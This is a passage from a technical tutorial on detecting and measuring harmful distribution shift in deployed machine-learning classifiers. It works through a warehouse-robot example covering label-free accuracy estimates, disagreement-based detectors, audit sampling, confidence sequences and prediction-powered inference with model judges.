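The error rate is 5.3% at home, 5.6% with more obstacles and 9.2% with glare. With a tolerance of, say, 7%, the shift would be harmless if the cause were more obstacles but harmful if it were glare. The error rate also doesn't count misses separately. They rise from 6 to 11 with more obstacles but stay at 6 with glare, so an operator who worries mainly about collisions needs a separate tolerance for misses.

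Concept shift can leave no trace in unlabelled data. Suppose 30 of every 1,000 patches at both sites show a cable cover, and the classifier marks all of them as free. Only the second site forbids the robot from crossing the covers. The photographs, confidence scores and flags then have the same distribution at both sites, but the error rate at the second is 8.3%. No calculation on unlabelled photographs can reveal the added errors, however many photographs the operator collects.

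### Why some assumption is unavoidable

*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves that an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on the new data cannot be determined unless some assumption about the shift leaves only one possible q(y|x). This holds even if the operator knows the source distribution p(x,y) and the distribution q(x) of the deployment inputs perfectly. If two different labelling rules both fit everything the operator knows, a classifier that follows one of them on the inputs where they differ is right if that rule is the true one and wrong if the other is. No method of estimating accuracy can therefore work for every kind of shift, so it is useful to ask what each method assumes.

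Covariate shift and label shift are the textbook assumptions, and each lets us estimate the error rate by reweighting the labelled source data. Each source example is weighted by q(x)/p(x) under covariate shift and by q(y)/p(y) under label shift. If we treat the robot's flag as the whole input, covariate shift gives each flagged home patch a weight of 140/101 and each unflagged one a weight of 860/899. The 47 false flags then count as about 65, the six misses still count as about six, and the error rate is 7.1%. Label shift gives the 5.6% in the "more obstacles" column of the table. Neither formula gives the 9.2% of the glare explanation, because glare changes both how free patches look and how likely a flagged patch is to be an obstacle.

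Unlabelled data can sometimes rule out an assumption. Under label shift, the new photographs must be a mixture of blocked and free patches that look as they did at home. If blocked patches at home had an average brightness of 0.4 and free ones 0.5, any mixture of the two should average between 0.4 and 0.5. An average of 0.7 over many new patches would therefore rule out label shift. An average of 0.49 would be compatible with label shift but would not confirm it.

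Such assumptions were still needed four years later. In their review of performance estimation, Leest and colleagues note that methods commonly assume that q(y|x) is unchanged.

### Estimates from confidence and agreement

Most classifiers output a confidence with each answer, so the average confidence is an easy estimate of accuracy. This works only if the classifier is calibrated, meaning that, for example, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. Garg and colleagues point out that networks calibrated on source data are seldom calibrated on data from a different distribution.

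Their own method instead uses labelled source data to find a confidence threshold with as many examples below it as the classifier gets wrong. The estimated error rate on new data is the share of examples below that threshold.

The robot's classifier got 53 of the 1,000 home patches wrong, so its threshold is the confidence that exactly 53 home patches fall below, say 0.71. These don't have to be the 53 it got wrong. If 90 of 1,000 patches at the second warehouse fall below 0.71, the estimated error rate is 9.0%, which points to glare. This assumes that the number of low-confidence patches still matches the number of wrong answers, which is plausible if glare makes the photographs ambiguous. The assumption fails if a reflection looks just like a pallet, because the classifier then gives a wrong answer with high confidence.

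The operator can also estimate the error rate by training two classifiers on the same data from different random starting points and measuring how often their answers differ on new inputs. This method misses errors when both classifiers give the same wrong answer, because it counts every agreement as correct.

Garg and colleagues compared these estimates with the true accuracy on many datasets. The table shows the average gap in percentage points for five of their comparisons.

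| Data | Average confidence | Agreement of two models | Confidence threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs, natural shifts | 6.0 | 6.2 | 0.8 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs, natural shift | 6.9 | 4.8 | 2.9 |
| Amazon product reviews | 2.4 | 17.9 | 1.6 |
| Living things of unfamiliar kinds | 26.1 | 23.5 | 11.4 |
| Objects of unfamiliar kinds | 29.9 | 29.6 | 18.3 |

The confidence threshold did best in each of these comparisons. The two explanations for the second warehouse imply accuracies 3.6 percentage points apart, so an estimate that is typically off by one point could help choose between them, but one that is off by 11 or 18 could not. The large errors come from tests in which each class included types absent from the training data, as when a model trained on some dog breeds is tested on others. A warehouse with unfamiliar equipment poses the same problem. The networks in the comparison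 are several years old, and newer ones may give smaller errors, but the impossibility proof applies to them too.

Garg and colleagues also describe a simple artificial problem in which their method can fail. Each input has one feature that always indicates the class and another that is merely correlated with it. If only the correlation changes, the method estimates accuracy correctly. If the reliable feature takes a narrower range of values than before, the method can overestimate the classifier's accuracy.

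### Training models to disagree

Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022), in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, examine whether the training data determine how to classify the new inputs. Their method, Detectron, takes a small batch of new, unlabelled inputs and further trains a copy of the deployed classifier. The copy is trained to stay correct on the labelled source data and to predict different labels from the original on as many of the new inputs as possible.

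The source data take priority because, with 50 new inputs, each contradiction counts only 1/51 as much as one right answer on the source data. Even 50 contradictions would not offset one extra mistake there. Detectron then sets aside the inputs on which the copy disagreed and trains another copy on the rest, up to five copies in all. The test statistic is the share of the batch that at least one copy contradicted.

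With enough training, a large network can learn to contradict the classifier on almost any data, including ordinary source data. The training therefore has to stop early, and the share of contradicted examples needs a baseline. To get one, Ginsberg and colleagues run the same procedure on 100 random batches of source data that the classifier has not seen. Detectron raises an alarm if the new batch's share is higher than in 95% of those runs, which keeps the false-alarm rate at about 5%.

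Suppose the home data contain thousands of dull grey patches, all free, and no shiny ones. A copy that has to get the home data right can hardly call a new dull grey patch blocked. But it can give a shiny patch either label, because neither affects its accuracy on the home data. An alarm from Detectron means that the home data don't determine the labels of many of the new patches, so the classifier's answers on them are guesses, though they may be right.

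Ginsberg and colleagues call a covariate shift harmful if models that do well on the source data disagree with each other more on the new data than on the old. This criterion differs from an error rate above a tolerance, but the two are related. Suppose that the labelling rule has not changed and that the network could represent it. If the classifier then makes more mistakes on the new data, models that do well on the source data can also disagree more there, because the true rule is one such model and contradicts the classifier wherever the classifier is wrong. But possible disagreement does not prove that the classifier is wrong. The method is therefore better suited to detecting that the training data no longer support a classifier's predictions than to showing that the classifier has become inaccurate.

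The experiments with Detectron used three shifts that do harm. CIFAR-10.1 is a newly collected test set for CIFAR-10 whose images look very similar to the old ones, yet the classifier's accuracy fell from 87% to 77% on it. On images of lymph-node tissue from a hospital that had supplied no training data, accuracy fell from 93% to 81%. On heart-disease records from other countries, one model's AUROC fell from 0.88 to 0.70. With only ten tissue images, Detectron detected the shift in 97% of runs, compared with 42% for the best competing method. With ten CIFAR-10.1 images, it detected the shift in only 37% of runs.

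Detectron needs the source data and has to train new networks for every batch, which is awkward on a robot. Nguyen and colleagues built D3M to run without training data, and it does the heavy computation in advance. The last layer of its network produces a range of plausible scores for each class instead of a single score. For a batch of inputs, D3M draws 5,000 random sets of scores from these ranges, turns each set into labels, and records the largest share of the batch on which any one set of labels disagrees with the classifier's normal predictions. Before deployment, the operator does this for 1,000 batches of held-out source data. In use, D3M raises an alarm if the figure for a new batch falls in the top 10% of those 1,000 figures.

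Nguyen and colleagues ran D3M on the three shifts from the Detectron experiments. The table shows how often several methods raised an alarm from batches of 50 inputs.

| Method | CIFAR-10.1 | Tissue images | Heart-disease records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box shift detection | 12% | 87% | 46% |
| Old-versus-new classifier | 4% | 59% | 98% |
| Ensemble of separately trained networks | 68% | 82% | 64% |
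| Detectron | 83% | 96% | 82% |
| D3M | 74% | 99% | 69% |

The CIFAR-10.1 column is the best argument for these methods. The images have barely changed, so tests that look for any difference between old and new data detect almost nothing, even though the classifier's accuracy has fallen by ten percentage points. On the heart-disease records, however, the classifier trained to tell old data from new beat both Detectron and D3M.

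D3M's results probably look better than they should. The figures for the competing methods are the ones Ginsberg and colleagues published using a false-alarm rate of 5%, whereas D3M had 10%. The table also omits a stronger version of Detectron, which measures the copies' average uncertainty and detected 92% of the CIFAR-10.1 batches and all batches of the other two datasets. Nguyen and colleagues chose D3M's settings partly for their detection rate on these same shifts, and they counted only training runs in which false alarms on source data stayed below 10%. An operator can also check false alarms on source data, but has no labelled example of the next harmful shift to tune the settings on.

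The results on the heart-disease records were also erratic. The average of 69% has a standard deviation of 33 percentage points across ten runs, and the average with 20 records (25%) was lower than with ten (38%). With batches of 200 inputs, D3M's detection rate was at least 99% on all three datasets and varied little between runs, so 200 is a more sensible batch size for a robot that can photograph that many patches in a short drive.

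The results above measure power to detect harmful shifts. To test whether D3M avoids raising alarms when a shift is harmless, Nguyen and colleagues used the hospital model that predicts death within 14 days. They trained it on records from before 2018 and applied it to each later half-year up to 2021. The patients changed over that time but the model's performance hardly did, and D3M raised few alarms, fewer than the competing methods. They then trained a model on patients aged 18 to 52 and mixed in patients over 85, whose death rate was 7.8%, compared with 0.8% for the younger group. Performance dropped clearly, and every method detected the shift. The harmless case is more informative, because such a large age difference is easy to detect, but it comes from only one dataset.

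Only the experiments support treating D3M's alarms as signs of harm, because no real shift can meet the condition in its theory. Nguyen and colleagues prove that disagreement between two models implies a higher error rate if the labelling rule is unchanged and disagreement rises by at least 2(κ + ε). Here ε is the error allowed on source data and κ is an upper limit on the total variation distance, the largest possible difference between the old and new probabilities of any event. But disagreement is itself such an event, so its probability can't rise by more than κ, which is less than the proof requires.

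### Predicting the classifier's errors

If a classifier's mistakes follow a pattern, a second model can learn it. In *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024) train a model on labelled source data to predict the size of the classifier's error from the input alone. These predictions are usually poor. In one set of experiments their R² was between 0.10 and 0.26, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always predicting the average. But a monitor can still work with poor predictions if they rank most of the large errors above most of the small ones.

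The method therefore only classifies each input as suspect or not, depending on whether its predicted error exceeds a cut-off. Amoukou and colleagues choose the cut-off on a separate set of labelled source data, to catch as many inputs with truly high error as possible while keeping false alarms below 20% of the suspects.

In deployment, the monitor tracks the share of suspects with a confidence sequence, a series of confidence intervals that stays valid however often one looks at the data. Amoukou and colleagues present two versions of the alarm. Once the terms that appear on both sides cancel, the more powerful version raises an alarm when the share of suspects has risen above its level in the source data by more than the statistical uncertainty and a chosen tolerance. This makes it a shift test on a single number, chosen because it tends to rise when errors do.

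The false-alarm guarantee assumes that mistaken suspects, which have a high predicted error but a low actual one, make up no larger a share of the data in deployment than in the source data. Suppose the robot's classifier errs mostly on dark patches near loading doors, and the second model has learned this. The alarm is justified at a warehouse with more loading doors, because suspects and errors rise together. But if the whole floor of a warehouse is dark yet easy to classify, only the suspects increase, and the alarm is false. Even when the assumption holds, the method can miss shifts. If the home warehouse had no glare, the second model had no examples of the errors that glare causes and may well predict a low error for patches with glare.

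When Amoukou and colleagues checked the assumption against true labels, it held in about half of the cases. In the others, the share of mistaken suspects usually rose only slightly, often by less than one percentage point. Adding the size of the rise to the alarm threshold restores the guarantee, but an operator can't measure the rise without labels. A tolerance of one or two percentage points would cover most of the violations they saw, but would somewhat reduce the test's power.

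They tested the method on more than 7,000 artificial shifts in four datasets, including house prices and bicycle rentals. For each shift, they left out part of the training data so that the model did badly on some group, then included that group in deployment. The method's power was 0.83, so it raised an alarm for 83% of the shifts that the same test would have flagged as harmful using the true errors. Its false discovery proportion, the share of alarms that were false, was 0.11. Averaging the predicted errors without a cut-off did worse, with a power of 0.67 and a false discovery proportion of 0.41.

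Results on natural shifts were more mixed. Amoukou and colleagues trained a model on each US state's 2014 census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, and applied it to the other states and to later years. Only 1.9% of the alarms were false, but the power was 0.48, so the method missed about half of the harmful shifts. They counted any increase in error as harmful, however small, so some of the missed shifts may not have mattered much. Even so, the absence of an alarm is weak evidence that the model's error has not increased.

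### Reproducing the shift on labelled data

An operator who has a good idea of what changed can copy the change onto data that already have labels. In the warehouse example, the operator adds artificial glare like that at the second warehouse to the 1,000 labelled home photographs and runs the classifier on them again. The worker's notes on those patches are still correct, because adding glare to a photograph doesn't change whether the patch is free. If the classifier now flags about 86 free patches instead of 47, glare of this kind can explain the alarm, and the operator has an estimate of how much it harms the classifier's performance. If the number of false flags barely changes, it is more likely that the second warehouse really has more obstacles.

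Leest and colleagues turn this idea into a procedure for models that work on database records. In one of their examples, a fault leaves the person's age blank in 60% of current records, and the software fills in 33. The procedure first blanks out ages at the same rate in the labelled reference records and fills in 33. It then reweights those records so that their mix of people matches the current one, using only features that the fault hasn't touched, such as country and activity. Finally it runs the model on the altered records and scores the predictions against the known labels.

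The combination matters because faults and changes in the population often occur together. When values were missing from the music-streaming records, the procedure's estimates of the F1 score were off by 0.068 on average, compared with 0.099 for ordinary reweighting, which treats everything as a change in the population, and 0.112 for assuming that nothing had changed. On loan records with missing values, however, assuming that nothing had changed gave the smallest error in F1, at 0.029 against 0.034.

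The same procedure can estimate how much a repair would help, by comparing the altered records with a version without one of the faults. A twelve-week simulation of the streaming service suggests that the size of a fault is a poor guide to its harm. In week 6, a failed join affected a substantial share of the records, but repairing it would have helped little, and a change in how the software recorded payment methods did more damage. In week 12, restoring an out-of-date activity table would even have lowered the F1 score.

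In most of these experiments, Leest and colleagues assumed that the operator had identified every fault correctly, and errors grew when some faults went unnoticed. In week 8 of the simulation, the model's performance fell sharply, but the estimate did not reflect the drop. The share of subscribers who left had nearly doubled since the week before. Leest and colleagues could not establish why, and reweighting on the recorded features did not reproduce the effect.

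Copying a change can even deal with concept shift if somebody knows about it. For example, if the second warehouse forbids the robot to cross cable covers, the operator can relabel home patches that show cable covers as blocked and recount the errors. The operator learns of this shift from the site's rules rather than from the photographs.

### Which method suits which case

For the warehouse robot, reproducing the shift is the natural first step, because lighting, lens dirt and camera settings are easy to imitate and the labelled photographs already exist. Unlike most of the other methods, it also gives separate figures for missed obstacles and false flags. It helps little when nobody knows what has changed.

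In that case, the choice depends on the kind of trouble the operator expects. Detectron and D3M suit a site with unfamiliar floors or equipment, where the training data may no longer determine the answers. Detectron has the better record with very small batches and suits an operator who can send photographs to a server that holds the training data. D3M can run on the robot itself, preferably with batches of a few hundred. Amoukou and colleagues' monitor suits a site where conditions the classifier is known to handle badly, such as dark patches near loading doors, may become more common. It can run continuously without a fixed batch size. The confidence threshold needs almost no computation and estimates the error rate instead of raising an alarm, but an operator should trust it only where the new site contains the same kinds of things as the old one.

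Running several of these monitors lowers the risk of missing a change in how the floor looks, but not the risk of missing a change in the rules, such as the one on cable covers. To find out about a rule change, the operator has to ask the site manager or send a worker to label some patches.

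## Measuring the damage with a few true labels

Labels from a worker at the second warehouse reveal every kind of mistake, including those caused by the ban on crossing cable covers. Measuring an error rate takes far fewer labels than retraining, as long as the operator picks the patches at random.

### Drawing an audit sample

An audit sample is a random sample of deployment data that gets reliable labels in order to measure errors. Suppose the robot photographs 1,000 patches a day for ten days. Each day a computer picks 40 of them at random, from different photographs, and the worker checks those patches before anyone moves a pallet. After ten days the worker has labelled 400 patches, and the classifier was wrong on 40 of them. The estimated error rate is 10%, with a 95% confidence interval of

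0.10 ± 1.96 × √(0.10 × 0.90 / 400) = 0.10 ± 0.029

or 7.1% to 12.9%. The whole interval lies above the 7% tolerance, though only just, so the shift is harmful.

The number of labels needed depends mostly on how close the error rate is to the tolerance. About 385 labels are enough to tell a 10% error rate from a 7% tolerance, but telling 8% from 7% takes about 2,800. Rare mistakes are also hard to measure. At home the classifier missed obstacles on 0.6% of patches. At that rate the worker would find two or three misses in 400 patches, too few to tell 0.6% from 1.2%.

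An operator who also wants labels for retraining may prefer the patches on which the classifier is least sure, because those labels tend to improve it more. But a sample chosen this way is useless as a direct measurement of the overall error rate. Suppose the classifier is unsure about 2,000 of the 10,000 patches and wrong on 30% of those, and wrong on 5% of the other 8,000. It then makes 600 + 400 = 1,000 mistakes, an error rate of 10%. If the worker labels 400 of the unsure patches, the classifier will be wrong on about 120 of them, and its error rate will seem to be 30%.

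The operator can correct for this by giving every patch a known chance of being picked and dividing each label by that chance. Suppose the worker labels 200 patches from each group and finds about 60 mistakes among the unsure ones and 10 among the rest. Counting every label equally gives an error rate of 17.5%. But each unsure patch had a 1 in 10 chance of being picked, so it stands for 10 patches, and each of the others stands for 40. The corrected count is 60 × 10 + 10 × 40 = 1,000 mistakes, or 10% again. The interval is about ±2.7 points, slightly narrower than for the plain random sample, and the operator has 70 labelled mistakes to learn from instead of 40. No correction works if the worker labels only unsure patches, because the 400 mistakes the classifier made confidently had no chance of being picked.

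### Checking the error rate as labels arrive

The interval of ±2.9 points is valid when the operator fixes the sample size in advance and checks the result once. An operator who recalculates the interval every evening and stops at the first bad result will raise too many false alarms, as happens with daily tests on the inputs.

The monitor that Podkopaev and Ramdas present in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* uses a confidence sequence instead and raises an alarm when

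Lₜ > U + ε

Here Lₜ is the lower end of the confidence sequence for the deployment error rate after t labels, U is an upper confidence bound on the source error rate, and ε is the largest increase the operator will tolerate. Let δ₁ be the probability that U is too low and δ₂ the probability that Lₜ is ever too high. If the error rate has risen by no more than ε and both bounds hold, then Lₜ is at most the deployment error rate, which is at most the source error rate plus ε, which is at most U + ε. A false alarm therefore requires one of the bounds to be wrong, so

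P(the monitor ever raises a false alarm) ≤ δ₁ + δ₂

This holds for any kind of shift, including concept shift, and for any error measure with a fixed minimum and maximum.

At the home warehouse, the classifier was wrong on 53 of 1,000 patches. With δ₁ = 2.5%, the upper bound U on the home error rate is about 6.9%. A tolerance of 7% allows an increase of 1.7 points over the measured 5.3%, so the alarm goes off when Lₜ exceeds 8.6%. Podkopaev and Ramdas also allow a fixed limit. The operator then compares Lₜ with 7% directly, and uncertainty about the home error rate no longer affects the alarm. Hoeffding's inequality, a simple bound that does not account for the variance of the data, would give a U of 9.6%. Podkopaev and Ramdas found that bounds that adapt to the variance are much tighter and detect harmful shifts with fewer labels.

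An interval that stays valid whenever the worker looks is wider than one designed for a single look. One standard confidence sequence, tuned to be narrowest at 400 labels, gives about ±4.6 percentage points at that count, compared with ±2.9 for a single look. If the true error rate were 10%, the sequence would need about 950 labels to show that the rate is above 7%, while a single look would need 385. But if the error rate were 20%, the sequence would typically raise an alarm after about 100 labels, and the worker could stop labeling then.

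In tests on corrupted images, the monitor ignored harmless changes. Podkopaev and Ramdas trained a small network on clean handwritten digits and set the tolerance at a ten-point increase in the error rate. Blurring the digits or drawing a zigzag across them did not consistently raise an alarm. Shifting and distorting them did, although this is arguably the mildest change to a human eye. In a similar test with artificial fog on colour photographs, only the thickest of three levels was consistently harmful.

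The deployment error rate in these tests is an average over the whole period since monitoring began. Averaging keeps the guarantee valid while the data drift, but it makes the monitor slow to react after a long period of low error. If the error rate jumps to 10% after 1,000 audit labels at 5.3%, the average passes 7% only after another 567 labels, and the alarm comes later still. The operator can avoid this delay by starting a new monitor when the robot moves to a new building. When nobody knows in advance when a change will come, the operator can start a new monitor at every label and act on the first alarm from any of them. This guarantees only that the average time to a false alarm is at least 1/δ labels, where δ is each monitor's false-alarm probability. With δ = 5% that is 20 labels, so δ has to be far smaller.

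Late labels delay the alarm by at least the time they take to arrive. If the worker's results take three days to reach the operator, the robot classifies 3,000 more patches in the meantime. With an error rate of 10% instead of 5.3%, it makes about 140 more mistakes on them than it would have at home. The false-alarm guarantee still holds if all labels are equally late. The label-free monitor of Amoukou and colleagues avoids the wait for labels but requires an extra assumption.

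The guarantee can fail if some labels arrive sooner than others. Suppose a bank approves only applicants it expects to repay. It learns of some defaults within months, but it has to wait five years to learn that a five-year loan was repaid. The first labels therefore all come from loans whose outcome the bank predicted wrongly. To avoid this bias, the bank has to wait until it knows the outcome of every loan in a sample.

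### Adding a cheap judge

A second model can often predict whether the classifier was right. For the warehouse, this judge could be a large vision-language model that runs on a server and classifies each photograph itself. It is inexpensive to run, so the operator uses it on all 10,000 patches, and it marks 7% of the classifier's answers as wrong.

The operator can't rely on that figure alone, even if the judge is usually right. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that a judge that is right 95% of the time can still misestimate the error rate by five percentage points in either direction. If the true error rate is 10%, its estimate could be anywhere from 5% to 15%.

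Prediction-powered inference uses an audit sample to measure the judge's bias and subtracts it. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, give the formula

corrected estimate = (judge's error rate on all items) − (judge's error rate on audited items − true error rate on audited items)

On the 400 audited patches, the judge marked 6.5% of the classifier's answers as wrong, but the worker found that 10% were. The judge's estimate is therefore 3.5 points too low, and the corrected estimate is 7% − (6.5% − 10%) = 10.5%.

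The same sum can be written as 10% + (7% − 6.5%). The 10% is the estimate from the audit, and the difference in parentheses uses the judge's results to make a small adjustment for chance in sampling. The judge finds a slightly higher rate of mistakes among all 10,000 patches (7%) than among the 400 (6.5%), which suggests that the 400 happened to be slightly easier than average.

The correction is unbiased however bad the judge is, provided the audited and unaudited patches come from the same distribution and the judge did not train on the audit labels. Auditing patches from the home warehouse would not work, because the judge may make different mistakes at the new site.

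The 95% interval is

± 1.96 × √(s²/n + v/N)

where n is the number of audited items, N is the number of items with only the judge's verdict, s² is the variance of the difference between verdict and truth, and v is the variance of the verdicts. Suppose the judge is wrong on 20 of the 400 audited patches. It counts 26 answers as wrong when there were really 40 mistakes, so it must have missed 17 mistakes and faulted three correct answers. (Some of the 17 could be cable covers, since the judge doesn't know the site's rules either.) Then

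s² = 20/400 − 0.035² = 0.0488

v = 0.07 × 0.93 = 0.0651

and the interval is ±2.2 points, compared with ±2.9 from the 400 labels alone. It runs from 8.3% to 12.7%, more comfortably above the tolerance than before. To get the same precision without a judge, the worker would have to label about 700 patches.

The Rogan–Gladen estimator, an older approach, does worse here. It measures how often the judge catches a mistake (23 of 40, or 57.5%) and how often it faults a correct answer (3 of 360, or 0.8%), then solves for the error rate that would produce the judge's 7%. This gives 10.9% ± 3.2 points, a wider interval than without a judge. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that prediction-powered inference always has a smaller variance than Rogan–Gladen in large samples.

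### When the judge is not worth using

A poor judge can make the corrected estimate less precise than the audit alone, because its own errors add noise. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, acknowledge this weakness of the original method and add a weight λ:

estimate = 10% + λ × (7% − 6.5%)

Setting λ = 1 gives the original method, and at λ = 0 the judge's verdicts are not used. The best λ is close to the covariance between the judge's verdicts and the true labels, divided by the variance of the verdicts, so it falls towards zero as the judge gets worse.

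The table compares four possible judges for the warehouse. Each marks 26 of the 400 audited answers as wrong, but they differ in how many of the 40 real mistakes they catch.

| Judge's errors on 400 patches | Mistakes caught, of 40 | Interval with λ = 1 | Best λ | Interval with best λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 26 | ±1.9 | 0.93 | ±1.9 |
| 20 | 23 | ±2.2 | 0.81 | ±2.2 |
| 36 | 15 | ±3.0 | 0.49 | ±2.7 |
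| 60 | 3 | ±3.8 | 0.02 | ±2.9 |

Without the weight, the judge stops helping at about 35 errors, when it is still right 91% of the time. A program that called every one of the classifier's answers correct would be right 90% of the time. The last judge in the table does no better than chance at picking out mistakes, and the best weight for it is close to zero.

The weight is estimated from the audit labels, so it is uncertain too. *PPI++* claims that its intervals always improve on those from labels alone, but *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows that this holds only as the number of labels becomes large. For normally distributed data, the judge helps only if the correlation between its verdicts and the truth exceeds 1/√(n − 2), where n is the number of labels. That limit is 0.24 with 20 labels and 0.05 with 400. The judge with 20 errors has a correlation of 0.69, well above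 both. An operator with 400 labels therefore risks little by trying a judge, but with 20 labels a weak judge can make the estimate worse.

Mani and colleagues also found that using the same labels to choose the weight and estimate the error rate tends to make the interval too narrow. They recommend splitting the labels in half, choosing the weight on one half and estimating the error rate on the other, then swapping the halves and averaging the two results.

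Even a good judge saves a limited number of labels. With unlimited unlabelled data and the best weight, n true labels give the same precision as n/(1 − ρ²) labels would without the judge, where ρ is the correlation between verdict and truth. When ρ is 0.69, the labels go 1.9 times as far. Dorner and colleagues prove that this factor cannot exceed two if the judge is no more accurate than the model it judges. In their experiments with language models, savings above a factor of two were rare and occurred only when the strongest judges assessed much weaker models. A much stronger judge may well be available for a small classifier on a robot, but none exists for a new model that is itself among the best.

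### Continuous monitoring with a judge

*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses the corrected estimate in Podkopaev and Ramdas's alarm rule. At each time step, the monitor receives one labelled item and 15 unlabelled ones. It calculates the corrected error rate for that step, averages it with those of all earlier steps, and builds the confidence sequence from the result. It chooses λ using only the previous 60 steps, because using the current step would bias the estimate. The false-alarm guarantee then holds regardless of the judge's quality.

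In one test, Zhang and colleagues monitored Qwen2-VL-2B, a small language model, as it answered questions from several standard collections, including medical exams. From step 200, they added harder questions that the model could not answer. The average error rate since the start crossed the permitted limit at step 280. The monitor that used labels alone raised an alarm at about step 530, and the one that also used a language model as judge did so at about step 500. The judge's 7,500 verdicts therefore shortened the delay from about 250 steps to about 220 and saved about 30 labels.

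The saving depended heavily on the judge. The table shows the average step at which the alarm went off for five judges, with and without a tuned weight.

| Judge | Fixed weight (λ = 1) | Tuned weight |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 528 | 509 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 519 | 498 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 492 | 477 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 486 | 472 |
| GPT-4.1 | 461 | 450 |

With a fixed weight, the weakest judge gave almost no improvement over using labels alone. The strongest judge, with a tuned weight, cut the delay after the crossing by about a third, to 170 steps. All five judges are older models, and a stronger one should reduce the delay more.

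In a further test on images, Zhang and colleagues used deliberately inaccurate judges. With a tuned weight, the monitor did about as well as with labels alone, and with a fixed weight it could do worse. This is partly because the correction widens the range of possible values. A step's error rate normally lies between 0 and 1, but with λ = 1 the corrected version can range from −1 to 2. The confidence sequence has to allow for the wider range, so the judge must reduce the variance enough to make up for it.

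The monitor's default setting was generous, allowing a false alarm in up to 25% of deployments. In a check with a 15% target, the false-alarm rate stayed below the target throughout. An operator who wants a 5% rate will have to wait longer for true alarms.

A classifier can even be used as its own judge, but only through its confidence, because comparing its answers with themselves never reveals an error. Zhang and colleagues measured the squared difference between the classifier's class probabilities and the true label, using the classifier's own answer as the label for unlabelled images. As noise on the images increased, this monitor raised an alarm at about step 760, compared with 790 for a monitor using only the true labels.

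The monitor needs at least one true label at every step to keep its guarantee free of assumptions. When labels come only every k-th step, Zhang and colleagues fill the gaps with a label-free estimate. This estimate is valid only if its mistakes do not become too common after the shift. The combined monitor was faster than one using the sparse labels alone. An operator who wants the stronger guarantee can make each step long enough to always include a patch the worker has checked.

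## Acting before labels arrive

The audit at the second warehouse takes ten days, and the operator must decide what the robot does in the meantime. It can carry on as before, skip doubtful patches, drive more slowly, wait for a person to take over, or go back to an earlier version of its software. The operator can also adjust the classifier using the home labels and the new unlabelled photographs.

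### Fallbacks

Carrying on makes sense if the likely harm is small. For example, the operator may have added artificial glare to the home photographs and found that it caused extra detours but no extra misses.

With abstention, the classifier gives no answer when its confidence is below a threshold. The robot then treats the patch as blocked or sends the photograph to a worker. If 90 of 1,000 patches a day fall below the threshold and a worker judges each in a minute, the work takes an hour and a half a day. Abstention suits unfamiliar objects, which may not belong to any of the classifier's classes. It doesn't catch obstacles that the classifier confidently marks as free.

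*Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, a 2024 survey by Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, reports that the most widely used reaction to a dangerous error is to switch to a simpler control program that doesn't need the suspect model. This is hard for systems that rely on cameras, because they often have no other way to tell what is in front of them. Their designers usually fall back on emergency braking or a human driver. Braking can be dangerous on a highway, as can handing over control when the driver has no time to react. A warehouse robot is easier to make safe, because it can stand still until a person arrives, or move slowly enough for a contact bumper to stop it in time.

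Sikar and Garcez (2024), in *Evaluation of autonomous systems under data distribution shifts*, argue that a system should halt or hand over control once the shift passes a measured limit. They took frames from a driving simulator, brightened or darkened every pixel by up to 120 steps on a scale of 0 to 255, and compared a network's steering with the reference steering. The network steered acceptably at a shift of 40, was borderline at 80 and failed at 120. Such a limit is easy to apply, but theirs comes from a toy example and covers only brightness, so an operator would have to measure a new one for glare.

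Ferreira and colleagues also list repairs, such as backup sensors and software that removes haze or water drops from an image. The operator must know the cause to use these. Rolling back to earlier software helps if the alarm followed an update. The classifier hasn't changed since the robot left the home warehouse, so there is no update to undo.

### What a needless stop costs

Suppose the robot classifies 1,000 patches a day. Each false flag causes a detour that costs $1. A missed obstacle costs $100 on average, because one in 20 leads to a collision that costs $2,000. If the robot crawls, the bumper prevents nine in ten of these collisions, but the lost time costs $800 a day. Stopping the robot completely costs $1,000 a day.

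Either glare or an increase in obstacles could explain the 140 flags. They could also come from bad light, in which the classifier catches only 30 of 60 obstacles and flags 110 free patches. The table shows the daily cost in dollars.

| | More obstacles | Glare | Bad light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 1,145 | 686 | 3,110 |
| Crawl | 955 | 946 | 1,210 |
| Stop | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Each action is cheapest under one of the explanations. Stopping under glare costs $314 a day more than carrying on, while carrying on in bad light costs $2,110 a day more than stopping. If glare and bad light were the only possible explanations, the operator should carry on while the probability of bad light is below 12%, crawl between 12% and about 20%, and stop above that. Stopping can therefore be the right choice even when it is probably unnecessary. These costs exclude injuries, and including them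 would lower both thresholds.

The operator can also shorten the wait by having a worker check 40 randomly chosen flagged patches. About 27 will be real obstacles if obstacles have become more common, about 15 if the cause is glare, and about nine if it is bad light. These labels could rule out one or two explanations within a morning, but they can't replace the audit because they don't cover unflagged patches.

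### Reweighting the home labels

Under covariate shift, the home labels are still correct, and the operator can retrain on them with the weights w(x) = q(x)/p(x) that also serve to estimate the error rate. This is importance weighting, which *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) credits to a paper by Shimodaira from 2000. If L(x) is the classifier's average loss on input x, then

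average loss in deployment = Σ q(x) L(x) = Σ p(x) × [q(x)/p(x)] × L(x)

The right-hand side is a weighted average over source data, so training on that data with these weights minimises an estimate of the loss at the new site.

The estimate becomes unreliable when a few examples have very large weights. Suppose half of the patches at the second warehouse are dark, but only 20 of the 1,000 home patches were. Each dark home patch then gets a weight of 0.5/0.02 = 25, and each of the others about 0.51. A common measure of how much information is left is the effective sample size,

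n_eff = (Σw)² / Σw²

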